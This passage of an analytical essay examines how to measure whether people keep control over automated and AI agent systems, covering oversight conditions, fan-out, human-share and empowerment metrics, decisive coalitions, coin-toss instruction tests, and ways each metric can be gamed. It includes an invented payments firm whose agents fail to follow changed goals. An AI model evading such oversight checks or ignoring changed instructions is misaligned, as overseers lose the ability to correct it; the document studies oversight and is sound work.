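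The table has no example of a steady ratio with steady control, but such systems are probably common. Nobody has a reason to hold an inquiry or publish a paper about a program that works much as it did last year.

A larger fall in the ratio isn't a reliable sign of greater danger either. Human checks per decision fell to almost nothing under Robodebt, as human approvals do under auto mode. Yet Robodebt sent hundreds of thousands of people unlawful debts, while auto mode caught dangerous commands more often than people did. At the software company, written reviews per pull request fell by less than half, and we don't know whether the product suffered.

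Control seems to depend more on what replaced the human checks than on how many disappeared. Anthropic compared its program with people on the same dangerous commands, although in an artificial setting. Robodebt replaced staff with a calculation that gave the wrong answer for anyone whose income varied enough during the year. The department could have found this error by testing the calculation on a few hundred past cases with known answers before sending thousands of notices a week.

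### What hand-picked cases cannot show

A person deciding whether to rely on the ratio as a warning needs to know how often it gives a false alarm and how often it misses a real loss of control. A handful of cases can't provide either figure, especially if they became well known because something went wrong.

Suppose there are 1,000 automated systems, and people lose control of 50 of them over five years:

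| | People lost control | People kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio fell | 40 | 600 |
| Ratio held | 10 | 350 |

A journalist who investigated only the 50 failures would find that the ratio fell in 40 of them, so a falling ratio missed only 20% of failures as a warning. But she wouldn't see the 600 systems where the ratio fell and people kept control. Those are 63% of the 950 systems still under control, which is the warning's false-alarm rate. Only 40 of the 640 warnings, about 6%, were correct.

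A warning like this could still be useful if checking a system were cheap and losing control of it were very expensive. If each check costs $10,000, checking all 640 systems costs $6.4 million, or $160,000 for each real failure. That would be well worth paying to prevent a failure like Knight Capital's, provided the check could find the fault.

As automation spreads, the ratio could fall in almost every system. Treating a fall as a warning would then miss almost no failures, but only because almost every system would trigger the warning. An analyst could set a threshold, such as a tenfold fall in a year, but she would have to choose it before looking at the results. Otherwise, she could pick whichever number best separated the failures she already knew about from the other cases.

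Robodebt's ratio fell before its failure became undeniable, but one correct warning is weak evidence that a falling ratio predicts failure. A warning sign that missed 95% of failures would still catch a single randomly chosen failure one time in 20. Three correct warnings out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 63%. As with planted errors, it would take 59 in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. Failures that made the news aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

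A warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Measuring this lead time requires dates for both the fall in the ratio and the loss of control. At Knight Capital, the ratio collapsed only when the faulty router began flooding the market, which left no useful lead time. Robodebt's planned ratio might have given more than a year of warning, but the measured one gave very little. With Anthropic's testers, the ratio would have given no warning because it never changed.

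A fair test would choose the systems before anyone knew which would fail. Researchers could take every automated system in a public register, record its ratio each month, and have auditors who haven't seen the ratio judge whether people still have control. They would need to follow the systems for years. The software company would still be an undecided case, because its data end ten months after the order to double output, and a fault in unreviewed code could take longer to appear.

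## What should be measured beside the ratio?

An auditor judging whether people still control a system has to look at more than the ratio of human input to machine decisions, because control has held in some cases where the ratio fell and was poor in others where the ratio stayed the same. She also needs to know what control requires and how to observe it.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes oversight to be mainly for reducing risk. On its account, a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some action open to her would avert it (causal power), she knows when to take that action (epistemic access), she is able to carry it out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

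An overseer can meet three of the four conditions and still be ineffective. An alert, well-informed and well-meaning overseer can do nothing with a disconnected stop button, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". A person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a working button but find the job so dull that her mind wanders. A manager who is supposed to keep hiring fair may also have to invite only the best candidates, and the two duties can conflict.

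*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out another pair of conditions, for "meaningful human control", that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Neither condition requires a human input for each decision, so a system could meet both with a very low ratio.

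According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, there is still no agreement on how to put meaningful human control into practice. But each of the six conditions suggests something an auditor could observe:

| Condition | What to observe | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The share of trial overrides that change the outcome | The button may work on a test copy but not on the live system |
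| Epistemic access | Whether the overseer, asked at random moments, can say what the system is doing and what would stop it | She may have learned the answers to stock questions |
| Self-control | How many planted errors she catches early and late in a shift | The planted errors may be too easy |
| Fitting intentions | Whether she overrides less often when doing so costs her time or pay | She may simply have dropped some careless overrides |
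| Tracking | Whether decisions change when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does | The auditor can vary only the facts she thinks of |
| Tracing | Whether someone can name, for randomly chosen outcomes, a person who could have changed each one | The person named may be a scapegoat |

The row about intentions needs the most care. Having to explain an override can deter overseers from making one, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that it may also make them more attentive. A firm could require a report in a randomly chosen half of its cases. If staff override 4% of the cases that don't require a report and 1% of those that do, the firm knows that the requirement changes behaviour. It would then have to re-examine some cases from each half to learn whether the overrides it lost would have been good ones.

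Giving overseers a questionnaire might pick up some cases of missing control. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But a questionnaire wouldn't help with an overseer who doesn't know that her stop button is disconnected.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. Several other researchers have tried to quantify a person's part in what a machine does.

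### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers use fan-out, an estimate of how many robots a person can operate at once. In the version by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person has to spend on it before she can leave it alone again. Then:

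fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

If a machine runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can look after seven machines, because each needs her for only 5 minutes in every 35. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If each machine stands idle while she deals with it, this gives six, the number of her seven machines working at any moment.

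Researchers can estimate neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it makes progress. Olsen and Wood found that this method consistently overestimated how long people left robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they often gave robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines, because the person has to decide which one needs her and remember what it was doing. If each extra machine added half a minute to every interaction in the example above, she could manage five machines instead of seven.

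Fan-out exposes overload that the ratio of human input to machine decisions can miss, but only if someone specifies how long proper attention takes. In the hypothetical office with 50 agents, each agent needs an answer about every 30 minutes and gets 36 seconds of the supervisor's time. This gives a fan-out of exactly 50, so she seems to be coping. If she took the 200 seconds she would need to read one action, her fan-out would be just under ten.

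Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase neglect time just by slowing the robot down. A simple robot stops when it meets a tree, and its operator can see that it is stuck. But a software agent that has misunderstood its task may go on producing plausible work for hours, which would make its neglect time look excellent despite the mistake.

### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of an outcome remains uncertain once we know everything the machine observed, inferred and recommended. They attribute the remainder to the person:

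human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, Y is all the machine's information and choices, and H is entropy in bits. Suppose a program recommends approving half of all loan applications. If the reviewer always follows it, its recommendation completely determines the outcome and her share is 0. If she ignores it and decides on unrelated grounds, her share is 1. If she departs from it in 10% of cases, spread evenly over approvals and refusals, her share is about 0.47.

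Douer and Meyer applied this to a simplified weapon system in which a person and a machine each look at different evidence and try to tell targets from other objects. The person always has the final say. If she acts rationally and wants the same results as the machine's designers, her share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at this task, and is close to zero when it is three times as good. The model gives the same results whether she has to approve each attack or can only stop it.

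Her share is larger when she and the designers disagree about how serious mistakes are. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, and her share is below 10% when her threshold for attacking matches the machine's. It rises to between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten.

Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may be there only to satisfy the rules. She may then take the blame for harm she could hardly have prevented, which is a good reason to calculate her share of influence over the outcome before giving her the job.

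To compute the ratio, a firm needs records that pair what the machine knew with what finally happened, collected while the system and its users are reasonably stable. But the result is hard to interpret as a measure of control. A loan reviewer who departs from the program in 10% of cases scores 0.47 whether she is correcting its mistakes or overriding it at random. She may also want a low ratio, if the program decides better than she does and serves her goals.

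The measure also leaves out choices that people made earlier. A thermostat's readings and settings completely determine when it switches the heater, so its owner's share of each switching decision is 0, even though she chose the temperature.

### What a person could do

Records of input can look the same for a contented thermostat owner and for one whose dial has jammed. Empowerment separates the two, because it measures what someone could bring about, whether or not she does. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

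empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. If each of the 32 positions on the dial reliably produces a different temperature, the owner has five bits of empowerment, even if she rarely turns it. She has none if the dial is disconnected, because the capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state (*Efficient Empowerment*, 2015).

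Calculating empowerment requires knowing what would follow from every available action. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions and ten billion sequences of ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive" and adds that influence counts only if the agent can observe it. A manager's effect on thousands of customers would not count if the manager never heard about it.

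A person can also have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces for a user with four possible goals and three moves. One gives her seven switches unrelated to any of her goals. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which gives her eight options per move, or nine bits over three moves. The other interface lets her reach whichever goal she has, but offers only 13 distinguishable courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the useless switches.

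Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a similar problem with goal revelation, their term for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a user pursues one of two goals, and an interface delivers it 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, she never gets what she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. In practice she might notice the swap and press the opposite button, but the calculation assumes she behaves as before. An auditor still has to check both that outcomes depend on what people ask for and that people get what they asked for.

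A measure by Heitzig and Potham, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt, estimates how likely a person would be to reach each goal on a list if she pursued it. It then raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and adds up the results, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. If the power is 2, one goal she is certain to reach counts as much as four goals she has an even chance of reaching. This measure comes closest to Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set goals and get them, but the result depends on who writes the list. The probabilities also can't all be estimated from logs, because the list includes goals that nobody has pursued.

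Logs can supply a rougher comparison. Suppose users of a system have four possible goals and reach the one they are pursuing 90% of the time. If an average session satisfies 3.6 of the four goals, a goal picked at random would also be satisfied 90% of the time, so there is no sign that the users' efforts made a difference. If an average session satisfies only one goal, a random goal would be satisfied 25% of the time, so the users' 90% success rate suggests that their efforts mattered.

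### Who can decide without whom

These measures concern one person and one system. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look instead at groups that make decisions together. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome when they agree, and minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

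Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten such trios. As AI systems take over seats, the trios change as follows:

| Seats held by AI | Votes cast by people | Trios made up only of people | Trios made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Each replacement lowers the human share of votes by 20 points, but the third matters most because after it the AI systems can decide things by themselves and people no longer can. An auditor who watched only the share of votes would have no reason to treat that step differently from the others.

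Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways this can happen: fewer people have decision-making roles, AI systems gain such roles, or AI systems shape which options people see. The third can happen even when people hold every decision-making role. If a program cuts 1,000 job applicants to three, a committee made up entirely of people can choose only among those three, so the auditor needs to know who or what drew up the shortlist as well as who voted.

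People can also hold formal voting power without really deciding, as Aghion and Tirole showed with their overloaded manager. A human majority that always adopts an AI system's recommendation decides only formally. To detect this, an auditor would need to see whether the majority still adopts the recommendation when it is bad.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to monitor how close they are to that state. A human dictator would also fit that description, so the coalition's membership matters as well as its size.

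They also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which would require expertise, institutional knowledge and working processes for deliberation. A refunds department that normally decides 5,000 claims a day could have its staff handle claims without agents for one day every quarter. If they finish 600, the firm would need more than eight times as many people to keep up, or would have to let customers wait. If the number drops every quarter, the firm is losing its ability to return to human decision-making.

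### Change the instruction and see what happens

All of these measures leave some doubt about whether an instruction caused an outcome or merely came before it. Suppose a manager usually orders her agents to cut refunds in late January, when refunds fall anyway because people have finished returning Christmas presents. The log will show refunds falling after her orders even if the agents ignore her. A comparison of agents with randomly chosen refund limits, as in the earlier example of a manager's test, avoids this problem. A more general version would work like this:

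1. The firm picks two instructions with different measurable results, both of which it would be willing to use on everyone.
2. On each occasion, a coin toss determines which instruction the manager sends.
3. Someone who doesn't know which one she sent records which result occurred.
4. The firm counts how often the result matched the instruction.

Because the coin toss has nothing to do with the season, a consistent match has to come from the instruction. The firm has to allow for chance, since a system that ignored every instruction would still match about half of them. Doubling the match rate and subtracting 1 gives a score of 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. After 50 tosses, the margin of error on the match rate is at most about 14 percentage points, so a rate of 52% would not be evidence of control.

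The result is also direct evidence on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, but only for the reasons behind those particular instructions. A swap like the one in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example would show up immediately as a match rate far below 50%.

Some instructions are too dangerous to randomise. A hospital shouldn't randomly switch off its software's checks for drug allergies, for example, although its staff could do so on a copy of the software with invented patients. A system may also follow small changes in its instructions but fail to follow a large one, such as an order to close a whole department. Even when people get what they ask for, the test doesn't show whether they asked for the right thing.

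### Two systems with the same ratio

Consider an online shop whose agents decide refunds and a payments firm whose agents block transfers that look fraudulent. Both are invented. In a month, each firm's agents make 100,000 decisions and its staff supply 1,000 inputs, so the ratio of human input to machine decisions is 0.01 for both. The other figures come from random audits, unannounced drills with harmless planted faults, and the coin-toss test:

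| | Online shop | Payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need correcting | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harm from each if nobody corrects it | $10 | $2,000 |
| Correction need weighted by harm | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Bad decisions still standing after human review | 200 | 90 |
| Harm from those that remain | $2,000 | $180,000 |
| Time until the harm is permanent | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Typical time to override in drills | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
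| Drills in which staff overrode the system in time | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Changes of goal that took effect | 48 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Weighted by harm, the payments firm has 20 times as much error to correct before review and 90 times as much left afterwards, because a wrongly blocked transfer may cause someone to lose a house, while a wrongly refused refund costs a customer $10. Counting errors alone makes the payments firm look better. Its agents make a tenth as many, and an audit of finished decisions would find fewer than half as many bad ones.

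The evidence that the payments firm has lost control is in the last two rows. Its staff rarely manage to reverse a decision before the harm is permanent, and 26 matches out of 50 is about what chance would produce. The agents mostly do what the firm wants, but it apparently could not get them to do something else if its wishes changed. High stakes alone don't show a loss of control, since a hospital can have a great deal at stake and still run its systems well.

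Twenty drills are enough to tell the shop and the payments firm apart. With 95% confidence, the shop's true success rate could be as low as 75% and the payments firm's as high as 32%, which still leaves a wide gap. A firm that wants to detect a gradual decline, such as from 95% to 90%, would have to run many more drills or combine the results of several quarters.

The ratio hides the difference because it counts all 1,000 inputs the same way, whatever they were. At the shop, 800 were corrections, 150 were reviews that changed nothing, and 50 were instructions for the coin-toss test. At the payments firm, 10 were corrections, 940 were approvals of transfers that the agents had already judged safe, and 50 were test instructions. If the payments staff spent their approval time reviewing blocked transfers instead, they might catch many more mistakes, but the ratio would still be 0.01.

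### Meeting the target with empty approvals

Suppose the payments firm's board worries about losing control and sets a target of 0.1 for the ratio of human input to machine decisions. The manager then needs 10,000 inputs a month. She adds an "approve" button to 9,000 routine transfers that the agents would have made anyway. Her staff can press it 9,000 times in five hours, at two seconds each. The firm meets its target, but none of the rows below the ratio in the table change.

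The board could respond by counting bits, since approvals that never vary carry no information. The manager could then tell her staff to reject a few transfers at random, which would raise the number of bits and harm some customers. She could also lower the count of machine decisions by recording ten transfers as one.

A quota may also push staff into a way of working that doesn't suit them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. These were their impressions, not a measurement of how many errors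 they found. But a target for the number of inputs would reward checking everything, and would count a careful decision about a borderline case the same as a quick click.

The alternatives have loopholes too:

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | How to raise it without adding control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort | How long machines work acceptably alone, and how much attention they need | Slow the machines down, or glance at each one more briefly |
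| Douer and Meyer's human share | H(Z given Y) / H(Z) | Paired records of the machine's information and the outcome | Override at random |
| Empowerment | max I(A; S) | What would follow from every possible action | Add switches that affect nothing anyone wants |
| Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions | Count the decisive groups and who belongs to them | Voting rules, members, and who sets the options | Give seats to people who follow the machine's advice |
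| Coin-toss test | 2 × match rate − 1 | Randomly chosen instructions and their results | Test only instructions that are easy to follow |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for its score on such a measure corrupts the measure, so they recommend using theirs for monitoring, not training. The same applies to managers whose bonuses depend on a score. Several measures are harder to fake at once than one. Random overrides would raise the human share at the payments firm, but they would also show up in the audit as new mistakes.

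Drills and coin-toss tests are probably the hardest to fake, if someone outside the firm chooses the faults, the instructions and the dates. A manager who knows which week the drill is can still put her best people on duty.
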